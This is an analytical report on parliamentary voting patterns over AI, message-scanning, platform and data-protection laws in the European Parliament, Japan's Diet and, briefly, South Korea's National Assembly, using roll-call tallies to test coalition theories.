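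Members also do not seem to have voted along national industrial lines in 2024. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the French government resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. French members of Parliament still backed the final law at a slightly higher rate than the chamber as a whole.

### The majority the EPP didn't use

The 2024 election gave the EPP, the largest group, a choice of partners. In March 2024 it could not have passed a law with only the groups to its right:

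EPP 158 + ECR 59 + Identity and Democracy 53 = 270 of 618 votes (44%)

By June 2026 it could:

EPP 168 + ECR 75 + Patriots 77 + ESN 22 = 342 of 654 votes (52%)

A united right would have won by 342 to 312 even if every other member had voted no. But if only 15 EPP members had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and a tied vote fails.

The EPP has used this majority on other subjects, joining the right in a November 2025 vote on rules that make companies report on pollution and working conditions in their supply chains. Anders Vistisen, a Danish member of the Patriots, said the EPP had joined "a responsible majority", according to Brussels Signal's *EPP joins new right-wing majority in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025).

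The EPP and the three groups to its right formed a majority again on 26 March 2026, the day of the first omnibus vote. Parliament voted 389 to 206 to open negotiations on a law for deporting people who have no right to stay in the EU. Those four groups supplied 347 of the yes votes, enough to win without anyone else.

The EPP sided with the centre and left on AI that day. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) lists 18 roll calls on amendments from the ECR and the Patriots, all of which failed. The closest vote was on an ECR amendment, which lost by 406 to 220. The three right-wing groups had about 184 members voting that day, so few of the 220 votes in favour can have come from the EPP. If the EPP's 167 voters had switched from no to yes, the amendment would have passed by about 387 to 239.

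The EPP also helped to keep a registration duty that the European Commission had proposed to drop. The AI Act lets companies decide that some systems in sensitive fields aren't high-risk, provided they register them. Parliament voted 444 to 176 to keep a registration requirement, and the number of votes against was close to the number of right-wing members outside the EPP.

The Left's amendments did even worse. One on the law's starting dates got only 66 votes, fewer than the 85 that The Left and the Greens together cast on the omnibus that day. MLex's *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* had reported a "clear right-left divide" in the amendments when members submitted them. In plenary, a centre majority rejected proposals from both sides.

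The EPP had several reasons to stay with the centre. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, had written Parliament's position with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, and it already contained the delay that businesses wanted. Parliament also had to agree a text with the Council before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would otherwise have started, and a more aggressive position might have slowed the negotiations. The possibility of a right-wing majority may still have affected the result, because the S&D and Renew knew that the EPP could turn to the right for votes if they refused any delay.

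The centre majority on AI has held across two laws and an election. But since 2024 it has depended on the EPP's willingness to keep working with the centre-left, which the EPP has not always done on other business regulation.

### Facial recognition divided members more sharply

Parliament voted 499–28 for the AI Act in June 2023, after a much closer contest over police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Commission had proposed banning this use except to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes. Parliament's committees removed the exceptions, and the EPP tried to restore them.

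The EPP's move surprised other groups because the EPP had already won a concession. Agence Europe reported on the eve of the vote that the committee text let police use facial recognition on recorded footage after a serious crime, if a court approved. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the law's two lead negotiators, accused the EPP of breaking an agreement.

Members kept the full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces by 335 to 235. They also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP passage saying that the technology's benefits could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). Renew, the S&D, the Greens and The Left opposed the EPP, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Most EPP members then voted for the whole law, so the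 final tally shows little of the dispute.

If members had divided over civil liberties, conservatives who distrust state surveillance should also have supported the ban. The vote totals allow a rough check. The four groups defending the ban held about 351 of the 705 seats, and 88% of all members voted on the law that day. At that turnout, the four groups would have cast about 309 votes, but the ban received 335. The EPP, the ECR and Identity and Democracy would have cast about 268, but the other side received 235.

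So some members on the right probably did not support the EPP. There can't have been many, and the 49 non-attached members could account for all of the ban's extra votes. The vote mostly divided the EPP from the groups to its left, and the liberals of Renew decided the outcome. The left–right baseline predicts nearly the same result.

Parliament rejected an amendment to prohibit harmful AI systems in migration control, according to *Big win for fundamental rights* by ECNL, a civil-society law group that supported the amendment. Some members who backed the ban to protect people from surveillance in public squares were evidently less willing to restrict AI at the border.

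The full ban didn't survive the talks with the Council either. The final AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in roughly the three situations that the Commission and the EPP had wanted, usually with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Almost every S&D member and 91% of the Greens still voted for the law in March 2024. They had defended the ban on the floor but didn't think losing it justified rejecting the whole Act. Later votes on scanning private messages are a better test of whether a civil-liberties coalition exists, because such a coalition would have had more at stake.

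### General-purpose models drew few contested votes

Parliament's 2023 position would have required developers of general-purpose and generative AI to assess and reduce risks, register their models in an EU database, label AI-generated content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Benifei suggested bringing the rules for these models into force early. ChatGPT was then only six months old, so a floor fight over these rules would have been unsurprising.

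The roll calls show little sign of a split over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 recorded votes before the final one. Ten concern Article 5, which contains the banned practices, and no heading mentions the article on general-purpose models. Groups usually request roll calls to advertise their own position or expose someone else's, and in 2023 they did so on surveillance. The main arguments over general-purpose models came later, in closed talks with governments, so no recorded vote shows which members would have accepted weaker duties.

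Some of the March 2026 votes came closer to the subject because they concerned who enforces the law. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. The omnibus strengthened the office and extended its role to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Patriots tried to delete these changes and lost by 443 to 195, with no abstentions. Two ECR amendments to the same article lost by similar margins. The votes for these amendments again roughly matched the size of the three right-wing groups, so the EPP must have backed central supervision of the largest companies almost unanimously.

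Nationalist parties generally dislike moving powers from national capitals to Brussels, which may explain these votes better than their views on AI. Josh Hawley, who defended state AI laws in the US Senate, also wanted compulsory testing of models, but the Patriots weren't asking for that.

Another Patriots amendment directly tested support for economic nationalism, and Parliament voted on it in two parts. The first would have let smaller companies meet several of the duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management and record-keeping, in a simplified way. Parliament rejected it by 427 to 206. The second would have limited this benefit to AI systems trained on computers inside the EU or built on models trained there. It lost by 479 to 112, with 38 abstentions.

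The Patriots received 94 fewer votes when they added the European condition. The Patriots and the ESN had 110 members voting on the omnibus that day, so most of the ECR probably supported lighter rules but refused to reserve them for AI trained in Europe. An alignment based on industrial interests would have required members from the centre and left to vote for the condition to support European data centres against American ones, and hardly any can have done so.

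## European Parliament votes on message scanning, platforms and personal data

The centre majority that passed both of the EU's AI laws broke apart in 2026 over the narrower question of whether companies may scan private messages for child abuse material. The European Parliament voted on it twice in March and again in July. The liberals and Social Democrats split, and Greens sometimes voted with hard-right nationalists. These votes are a better test of the civil-liberties alignment than the 2023 vote on live facial recognition, because the scanning law was entirely about surveillance.

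### What the exemption allows

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, but it did not cover messaging apps and web-based email until December 2020. Some providers were already scanning users' messages for child sexual abuse material, and the directive did not permit them to continue. In 2021 the EU therefore passed a temporary exemption, which Parliament approved by 537 to 133. The EU later extended it to 3 April 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law to replace the exemption. Opponents call both measures "chat control".

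The exemption allows companies to scan but doesn't require them to. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes several permitted methods. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with a database of verified abuse images. Classifiers, including AI systems, look for signs of abuse in uncatalogued material, or for signs in a conversation that an adult is grooming a child.

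Hash matching produces over 90% of reports, according to Patrick Breyer's *End of “Chat Control”*. Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of Parliament who campaigns against scanning, also cites German federal police figures that 48% of the chats companies disclosed were irrelevant to any crime. Supporters of scanning say the reports help police find victims. Before the second March vote, four European commissioners urged members to put "the protection of children, not that of perpetrators" first, according to heise online's *Chat control*.

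### 11 March: a large majority for a narrower exemption

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption unchanged until April 2028. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted down a motion to reject the extension, by 435 to 172, with 14 abstentions. It then approved a shorter and narrower version by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions. That version would have ended the exemption in August 2027 and required a judge's approval for scanning.

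The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) and *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Group | Reject the extension | Approve the narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 39–2–1 | 25–18–0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 43–0–4 | 44–0–3 |
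| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 18–95–0 | 113–2–1 |
| Renew Europe | 11–57–0 | 54–11–4 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | 3–160–3 | 155–1–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 8–65–0 | 40–9–22 |
| Patriots for Europe | 17–45–0 | 22–25–14 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | 12–7–5 | 1–16–8 |
| Non-attached members | 21–4–1 | 4–21–2 |

The Greens wanted the exemption to lapse, but after losing that vote they accepted the version with judicial approval. The Left faced the same choice and split 25 to 18.

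Many ECR and Patriots members probably had the opposite complaint, that the restrictions went too far. Thirty-one ECR members and 39 Patriots voted against the narrower version or abstained. Only eight ECR members and 17 Patriots had voted to reject the extension, so about 45 members of the two groups must have wanted scanning to continue but refused to back the restricted text. The 103 "no" votes therefore included members who wanted more scanning as well as those who wanted less.

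National delegations differed widely. 47 of 86 Germans voted to reject the extension, and none of the 49 Poles did. Much of this reflects group membership, since Poland elects many EPP and ECR members and few Greens. The National Rally is an exception, because its members broke with most of the Patriots group and, like every other French member who took part, supported the narrower version.

### 26 March: the majority disappears

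Parliament's negotiators failed to reach a deal with the Council on 16 March. The Council had backed the Commission's two-year extension without changes, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Heise online reported that governments apparently feared any limit they accepted would set a precedent for the permanent law.

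The EPP then forced another vote. On 26 March members rejected the extension by 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed a week later. Support had fallen by 230 votes in 15 days, so the majority of 11 March had agreed on a bargaining position but was not a durable coalition.

Groups that worry about surveillance can't have defeated the extension alone. The Left, the Greens, the S&D and Renew had 260 members voting on the AI omnibus that day. Even if all 260 opposed the scanning text, about 50 more "no" votes must have come from the EPP, the groups to its right or the non-attached members.

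Campaigners disagree about why the proposal failed. In Breyer's account, members first removed the automated assessment of unknown photos and chat texts by a single vote, and the amended proposal then failed. If so, some supporters of scanning may have stopped supporting the text because they thought it had become too weak. European Pirates' *EU Parliament Votes Down Chat Control 1.0, Rejecting Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports instead that conservatives had a safeguard removed and that a majority then refused to support the text. It also gives the margin of the final vote as one, when the official margin was 83. Breyer's account fits the record better, but some members may still have voted no because they wanted more scanning and others because they wanted none.

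### July: 314 votes were not enough

EU governments revived the exemption by using the second reading. At first reading, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. If the Council disagrees with Parliament's position, it can adopt its own text and send it to Parliament. Parliament can then reject or amend that text only with an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all its members. If Parliament does neither before the deadline, the Council's text becomes law.

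Parliament had 719 members in July, so the threshold was 360 votes. Being absent or abstaining had the same effect as voting for the Council's text.

On 2 July, the Council adopted a position that would have restored the old exemption until April 2028. Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president and an EPP member, had suggested this route to governments, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that campaigned against the exemption. The EPP asked for an urgent procedure, which bypassed the civil liberties committee and put the text on the agenda of the last session before the summer break, when many members are away. Parliament agreed on 7 July by 331 to 304, with 11 abstentions.

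Two days later members voted on the law itself:

| Proposal on 9 July | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | Failed, 46 short |
| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed, 38 short |
| Ban scanning for unknown abuse material | 345 | 237 | Failed, 15 short |
| Ban scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed, 14 short |
| Amendment 29, to Article 11 | 353 | 254 | Failed, 7 short |
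| Exclude end-to-end encrypted messages | At least 360 | – | Passed |
| Reject the text as amended | 276 | 286 | Failed |

The European Parliament's procedure summary, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, confirms both rejection votes and lists 17 abstentions on the first and 30 on the second. EDRi gives the tallies for the three amendments on what companies could scan.

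Five of these proposals would have passed under the first-reading rule. The first, which won 52% of the votes cast, would have rejected the law. But the claim that the exemption returned against the will of the majority holds only for the Council's original text. After members excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, the second attempt to reject the law failed to win even a simple majority. At least 38 members who voted to reject the original text did not vote to reject the amended one. Some may have left the chamber, since 15 fewer members voted, but the protection of encryption probably persuaded others.

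The Council accepted the amendments on 23 July. In the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France recorded its "serious concern" about the encryption exclusion, but it agreed to the amendments so that scanning could resume quickly. The new exemption began on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

### Who joined whom in July

The group figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* and *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*. They again list votes for, votes against and abstentions.

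| Group | Use the urgent procedure (7 July) | Adopt amendment 29 (9 July) |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0–29–1 | 34–0–1 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0–49–0 | 49–0–0 |
| S&D | 80–39–5 | 52–59–0 |
| Renew Europe | 28–46–0 | 57–12–0 |
| EPP | 172–1–2 | 2–163–0 |
| ECR | 17–52–2 | 62–1–3 |
| Patriots for Europe | 34–35–1 | 50–18–1 |
| ESN | 0–25–0 | 25–0–0 |
| Non-attached members | 0–28–0 | 22–1–2 |

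The EPP provided just over half of the votes for the urgent procedure, and the S&D provided most of the rest. The Left, the Greens, the ESN, most of the ECR and most of Renew opposed it. The centre-left joined the centre-right while both ends of the chamber opposed them, so the vote didn't follow the left–right order.

Dislike of surveillance explains only part of that opposition. Irena Joveva, Renew's negotiator on the law, complained that the Council, "with the backing of one political group", had forced the vote on Parliament, according to Renew Europe (2026). A member could support scanning and still object to skipping the committee, or to governments sending back a law that Parliament had just rejected.

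Amendment 29 came closer to passing than any other failed proposal. HowTheyVote.eu identifies it only by its number and article, so the vote is better evidence of who was willing to change the Council's text than of what they wanted instead. The ECR supported it almost unanimously, although in March 89% of the group's voting members had opposed ending the exemption. Resentment of the EPP's tactics, or something specific to Article 11, is a more likely explanation for the change than a sudden new concern for privacy.

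By contrast, the S&D became more divided. Its agreement index fell from 0.96 on the narrower exemption in March to 0.30 on amendment 29. Nearly all its members could support limited scanning, but they disagreed over whether to accept the Council's terms or risk having no exemption.

EDRi argues that the July votes strengthened Parliament's position in talks on the permanent law, because a deal at first reading needs only a simple majority. The narrow defeats suggest that a deal allowing unrestricted scanning would be hard to pass. But many members who voted for amendments in July might accept a permanent law they had failed to improve, as the Greens did in March.

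By late November, the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They still disagreed about scanning for new material and grooming. Parliament's team insisted on targeted scanning with a judge's permission, and officials were apparently discussing ways around this, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The talks were due to finish on 8 December with important points still open, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

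### Platform and data laws divided members less

Parliament has passed platform laws by much wider margins. In July 2022 it approved the Digital Markets Act by 588 to 11, with 31 abstentions, and the Digital Services Act by 539 to 54, with 30 abstentions. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology firms treat competitors and business customers. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give regulators access to data.

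Only 11 members voted against the Digital Markets Act, and every political group had far more members than that, so no group can have opposed it as a bloc. Conservatives who wanted open markets could support it along with left-wing members who distrusted large companies. Most of the firms affected were American, which made it even easier to vote yes. The votes are therefore poor evidence of how members would treat rules that mainly burden European companies.

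In November 2025 a broad majority also backed a resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 on social media and AI companions, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who had steered the Digital Services Act through Parliament, wrote it. Age checks affect adults too, so a strong civil-liberties bloc would probably have objected. But the resolution wasn't binding. In talks on the permanent scanning law, which will bind companies, negotiators agreed to drop the age verification provisions, EDRi reports.

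Data-protection law has a similar history. Parliament backed its version of the General Data Protection Regulation in 2014 by 621 to 10, with 22 abstentions. Almost all members could support privacy when the main burden fell on companies. The 2026 scanning votes also changed data-protection law, because the exemption suspends two articles of the ePrivacy Directive, but members had to weigh privacy against catching child abusers.

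The Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen parts of the General Data Protection Regulation would, among other changes, make it easier to train AI on personal data. Child protection isn't at stake, so members who care about privacy for its own sake should oppose the proposal even if they accepted message scanning. If the ECR supported it, that would confirm that the group's July votes had little to do with privacy.

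### Is there a civil-liberties bloc?

If there were a stable bloc on surveillance, the same groups would vote together each time. The table compares the 2023 vote on banning live facial recognition with two of the scanning votes, and includes the final AI Act vote to gauge attitudes to regulating companies. Percentages are shares of voting members.

| Group | Facial recognition ban, 2023 | Reject scanning extension, March 2026 | Amendment 29, July 2026 | AI Act, 2024 |
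|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | For | 93% for | 97% for | 14% for |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | For | 91% for | 100% for | 91% for |
| S&D | For | 16% for | 47% for | 99% for |
| Renew Europe | For | 16% for | 83% for | 90% for |
| EPP | Mostly against | 2% for | 1% for | 97% for |
| ECR | Probably mostly against | 11% for | 94% for | 64% for |

Only The Left and the Greens took the anti-surveillance side in every vote. Together they held 98 of 719 seats (about 14%) in July 2026. Renew and the S&D opposed cameras in public squares but mostly wanted to keep some message scanning, perhaps because abused children are easier to picture than the people street cameras might protect.

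The civil-liberties alignment requires libertarian conservatives, but there are few of them. Only three EPP members and eight ECR members voted to end scanning in March. The nationalist groups provided 29 such votes, but the predecessors of the ESN and the Patriots had probably sided with the EPP on facial recognition. Left-wing groups form the core of the opposition to surveillance, which is close to what the left–right baseline predicts anyway.

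The nationalist votes give the populist alignment some support. In March, 39 members of The Left and 12 of the ESN's 24 voting members backed the same motion to end the exemption, while nearly the whole EPP and most of the S&D opposed it. On the AI omnibus, by contrast, The Left and the nationalists wanted opposite changes. But nearly three-quarters of the Patriots, a much larger group than the ESN, voted against the motion.

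### Access to AI models

A frontier safety law might let authorities test a company's model or inspect its code. The AI Act already gives the AI Office such powers over general-purpose models, and most Greens voted for the Act. They evidently don't see inspecting a company's product as the same kind of intrusion as reading people's messages. Members of The Left mostly opposed the Act, but usually because they wanted stronger protection from AI.

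In July the ECR and the Patriots joined the Greens in the majority for amendment 29, but in March the two groups had mostly tried to block new powers for the AI Office, while the EPP had helped to defend them. The July majority would therefore split over access to models. The old centre majority is a better guide to votes on that subject than the scanning votes are.

That could change if a safety law covered users' conversations, for example by requiring developers to scan chatbot logs for signs that someone was building a biological weapon and to report suspects to the police. Members would face much the same issues as they did over message scanning, including false reports, judicial approval and the treatment of people under no suspicion. The Greens and The Left would probably resist, and Renew and the S&D might divide again. A law that gave authorities access to models and test results,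 but not to private conversations, would avoid most of that dispute.

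## Party positions on AI and data laws in Japan's Diet

Members of Japan's Diet are rarely free to break with their party, so a vote in a chamber of several hundred people reflects only about ten separate decisions, one for each party. In the European Parliament, by contrast, French liberals and Socialists could abstain on the EU's AI omnibus while the rest of their groups voted yes.

Most of the evidence on the parties' AI positions comes from two laws. Nearly every large party supported the AI Promotion Act of May 2025, but the same parties were divided over the July 2026 revision of the personal information law, which made it easier to use personal data to develop AI.

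### What the Diet records

The lower house tends to vote by name only on matters the parties openly contest. Members vote by name to choose a prime minister, and in March 2026 they did so on a motion to dismiss the chair of the Budget Committee, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Lower House Roll Call Conducted by AI Voice for 1st Time* (2026). They did not vote by name on either of the two laws, so neither has a lower-house tally.

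Two party yearbooks, the Liberal Democratic Party's *委員会別法律案審議結果* (2024) and the Constitutional Democratic Party's *国会レポート2025* (2025), list which parties opposed each bill, but not how many members of each party voted.

The upper house passed the 2026 revision of the Personal Information Protection Act by push-button vote, according to the lawyer Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026). Because parties require their members to vote together, the published names mostly show who was absent and the occasional member who voted against their party.

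This makes an industrial alignment almost impossible to detect in Japan. A Liberal Democrat whose constituents want a data centre and one who represents rice farmers will cast the same vote whatever they think. The other two alignments are easier to test because they imply that certain parties will vote together.

### The AI Promotion Act

The government argued that Japan had fallen behind on AI and that the public was uneasy about AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* cited surveys that found that 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States, and that 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation.

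The Act created a strategy headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, to draft a national AI plan. If AI seriously harms people's rights, the government can investigate, advise the companies involved and publish the names of malicious ones. The Japan Times reported that companies have to cooperate, but the law contains no penalties. Like South Korea's AI law, it centres on state support for research, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

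White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes the Act as a "fundamental law", one that sets broad policy and leaves detailed rules to later legislation. The government prioritized development in its draft AI budget for 2026, allocating 455.9 billion of the 502.7 billion yen to strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI and 1.1 billion to AI governance.

In the lower house, only the Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing populist party, opposed the AI promotion bill. In the upper house, the governing Liberal Democrats and Komeito, a centrist party with Buddhist roots, voted for it. So did the opposition's centre-left Constitutional Democrats, centre-right Innovation Party and centrist Democratic Party for the People (The Japan News, *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). Those five parties held more than 200 of the chamber's 248 seats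 in mid-2024.

The Constitutional Democrats thought the bill dealt poorly with risk. They objected that it didn't state a principle of human-centred AI or mention deepfake pornography, but they settled for a non-binding supplementary resolution asking the government to address these points, and voted for the bill. The party supported 52 of the 58 government bills that the lower house voted on in that session, so its vote for a law without penalties is weak evidence that it was enthusiastic about the government's approach.

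The Communists wanted a tougher law. The party's Satoshi Inoue asked for a ban on military uses of AI and warned that the bill would open the way to weapons that pick out and kill people, according to *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, a publication close to the party. Reiwa's "no" vote is harder to interpret because the party had opposed 40 of the 62 government bills in the 2024 session, so it was more likely than not to oppose a bill on any subject.

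The supplementary resolutions also touched on the concern behind frontier safety bills. The lower house's Cabinet Committee, in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which it described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The upper house's resolution on the same bill repeats the request. The request puts no duty on developers, and agreeing to it required no concessions from members.

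### The 2026 revision of the data law

Under the old rules, a company generally needed a person's consent to pass on their data. The revision removes that requirement when the recipient uses the data only to produce statistics or develop AI. A hospital could give records to an AI developer without asking the patients, provided the results can't be tied to any individual. Both must publish what they are doing and sign an agreement, and the developer can't use the data for anything else, such as scoring individuals or advertising to them.

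Ministers confirmed in committee that the exemption covers medical histories with names and addresses attached. They refused to require hospitals to remove names in every case, because much of the data is unstructured and the work would be a burden. But they said it would be illegal to hand over names that were plainly unnecessary and easy to remove, according to Watanabe's earlier report, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026).

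The revision also tightens some rules by giving people more power to stop companies using data on their faces, adding protections for children under 16, and introducing the law's first administrative fines. The fines take away the profit from a violation, but only in serious cases, such as those with more than 1,000 victims (Jiji Press, *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*, 2026). A party could therefore dislike the bill because it weakened consent or because its penalties were too mild.

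The lower house passed the bill on 26 May 2026. Sanseito, a nationalist party, and the Centrist Reform Alliance, which lower-house members of the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito had formed that January, opposed it. The upper house passed it on 10 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* reports that the Liberal Democrats, the Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted yes, while the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted no. The parties in favour held about 140 of the upper house's 248 seats after the July 2025 election, so the margin was far narrower than on the AI Promotion Act.

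Jiji gave the opponents a single shared reason, that the revision might disadvantage the public. Their arguments in committee were more varied:

- The Centrist Reform Alliance objected mainly to the use of medical data without consent. An existing law lets only certified organisations handle such data for research, and the alliance complained that the new exemption would let ordinary businesses do so under looser rules.
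- The Communists said the fines were too narrow, because a company that leaked data through poor security wouldn't have to pay one.
- Sanseito opposed the bill on grounds of digital sovereignty and economic security. Its members were among those who worried about foreign companies gaining access to Japanese data.

Sanseito's complaint had some basis. The law applies to foreign companies that serve people in Japan, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), but ministers admitted it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. The Democratic Party for the People raised similar worries about foreign companies and still voted yes, so the concern didn't determine how parties voted.

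Team Mirai, a small party founded in 2025 by the engineer Takahiro Anno, supported wider use of data but asked for clear rules and effective enforcement. It proposed the lower house's supplementary resolution with four other parties, including the Centrist Reform Alliance, which voted against the bill. In the resolution, the parties asked regulators not to interpret the exemption so narrowly that it lost its practical effect. The alliance considered the exemption too broad, but it may have accepted this request in return for the resolution's demands on security and children's data.

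### Who was in government

The governing coalition changed between the two laws. Komeito ended its 26-year partnership with the Liberal Democrats in October 2025, and the Innovation Party took its place. Leaving government gave Komeito a new reason to vote against government bills.

| Party | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Data law revision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | In government, yes | In government, yes |
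| Komeito | In government, yes | In opposition, no |
| Innovation Party | In opposition, yes | In government, yes |
| Democratic Party for the People | In opposition, yes | In opposition, yes |
| Constitutional Democrats | In opposition, yes | In opposition, no |
| Communists | In opposition, no | In opposition, no |

Leaving the coalition could entirely explain Komeito's switch, but not the Constitutional Democrats', because they were in opposition both times. Being in opposition didn't oblige a party to vote no, since the Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People voted for government bills while in opposition.

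The Constitutional Democrats had lost bargaining power, however. In 2025 the government lacked a lower-house majority and needed opposition votes to pass bills. That session, 10 of the Constitutional Democrats' 24 proposed amendments to government bills succeeded. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrats won a large lower-house majority and no longer had to concede much. In July, an upper-house committee rejected an amendment to keep sensitive data out of the exemption, proposed by the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and a small Okinawan group.

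Weaker bargaining power probably isn't the whole explanation. The government also had a comfortable majority in 2024, and the Constitutional Democrats still supported 51 of its 62 bills in the lower house. The failed amendment dealt with a specific part of the bill. A June briefing from the office of the Constitutional Democrat Ryo Koriyama (2026) contrasted decades of growing protection with a bill that could let data circulate without any say from the people concerned. The party opposed this bill, which took away a right to refuse, after accepting a law that promoted AI and placed little burden on the public.

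### Do Sanseito and the Communists form a bloc?

Sanseito and the Communists, which come from opposite ends of Japanese politics, both voted against the data law, but so did the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, two parties of the centre and centre-left. The vote therefore does not fit a populist alignment, which should have put those two parties on the other side.

The two parties also vote no so often that they are bound to coincide. In the 2025 ordinary session, the Communists opposed 33 of 58 government bills in the lower house and Sanseito opposed 22. If each had decided without any regard to the other's reasons, they would have opposed this many of the same bills on average:

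(33 × 22) / 58 ≈ 12.5

They both opposed the same 16 bills, slightly more than chance would suggest, but some of the bills came in linked pairs, which inflates the figure. Ordinary opposition to the government explains most of the overlap.

Their votes on technology and surveillance are a closer test. The table shows lower-house votes, except for the two from 2026, which are upper-house votes. "Not opposed" means the Constitutional Democrats' yearbook doesn't list the party among the opponents.

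| Bill | Communists | Sanseito |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, 2025 | No | Not opposed |
| Cyber defence, 2025 | No | No |
| Police access to electronic evidence, 2025 | No | Not opposed |
| Wider use of national ID numbers, 2025 | No | No |
| Reuse of civil court rulings as data, 2025 | Not opposed | No |
| National intelligence council, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Data law revision, 2026 | No | No |

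They agreed on three of the seven bills. Sanseito's position on the AI Promotion Act is less clear than it appears in the table. Some upper-house members outside the main groups voted against that bill, and Sanseito's few upper-house members may have been among them. On two other bills that year, Sanseito was the only party to vote no in the lower house, and these ungrouped members were the only ones to vote no in the upper house.

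Concern for civil liberties fits the Communists' record much better than Sanseito's. Sanseito didn't oppose the bill on electronic evidence, which lets investigators order telecoms companies to hand over data such as emails. On 27 May 2026, a day after voting against the data law in the lower house, Sanseito voted in the upper house for a national intelligence council that will bring together personal information from across the government. The Communists, the Constitutional Democrats and Reiwa voted against the council. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist, objected that no outside body would supervise the new agency, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Bill leading to intensification of general public surveillance becomes law* (2026).

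Nationalism explains both of Sanseito's votes that week more easily than a commitment to privacy does. The party objected to foreign companies holding Japanese data but not to the Japanese government collecting it, and a party committed to privacy would have struggled to support the intelligence council. Sanseito doesn't always side with the state, however, as its votes against the cyber defence and ID-number bills show.

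The Communists and Reiwa supported two platform laws in 2024, which gives some indication of what they want. One requires Apple and Google to open their smartphone systems to competing app stores and payment services. The other makes large platforms respond faster when people ask them to remove defamatory posts. Both were among only 20 of the session's 62 government bills that the lower house passed unanimously. Sanseito had no group in the chamber then, so these votes are not evidence of its views.

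The Communists and Reiwa were therefore willing to put binding duties on large technology companies, and their votes against the AI Promotion Act don't imply that they would oppose a frontier safety bill. The smartphone law was easier for every party to support because Apple and Google are foreign, as are most of the companies a frontier safety bill would cover. The greater obstacle is the cabinet, which drafts most successful bills and has said it wants Japan to be the world's friendliest country for developing and using AI.

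## Consensus and party-line votes in South Korea's National Assembly

South Korea's National Assembly publishes each member's vote, which Japan's lower house rarely does. The totals are still hard to interpret, because a lopsided result can mean that the parties agreed or that one of them walked out. On 26 December 2024 the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. A year later many of the same members fought over a law on false information online, which the conservative opposition called a gag on the press.

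### How the parties agreed on an AI law

Legislators first proposed a general AI law in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An early version followed the principle "permit first, regulate later". A privacy lawyer told Andrews that it failed in the previous Assembly because of worries about generative AI and deepfakes (*South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*).

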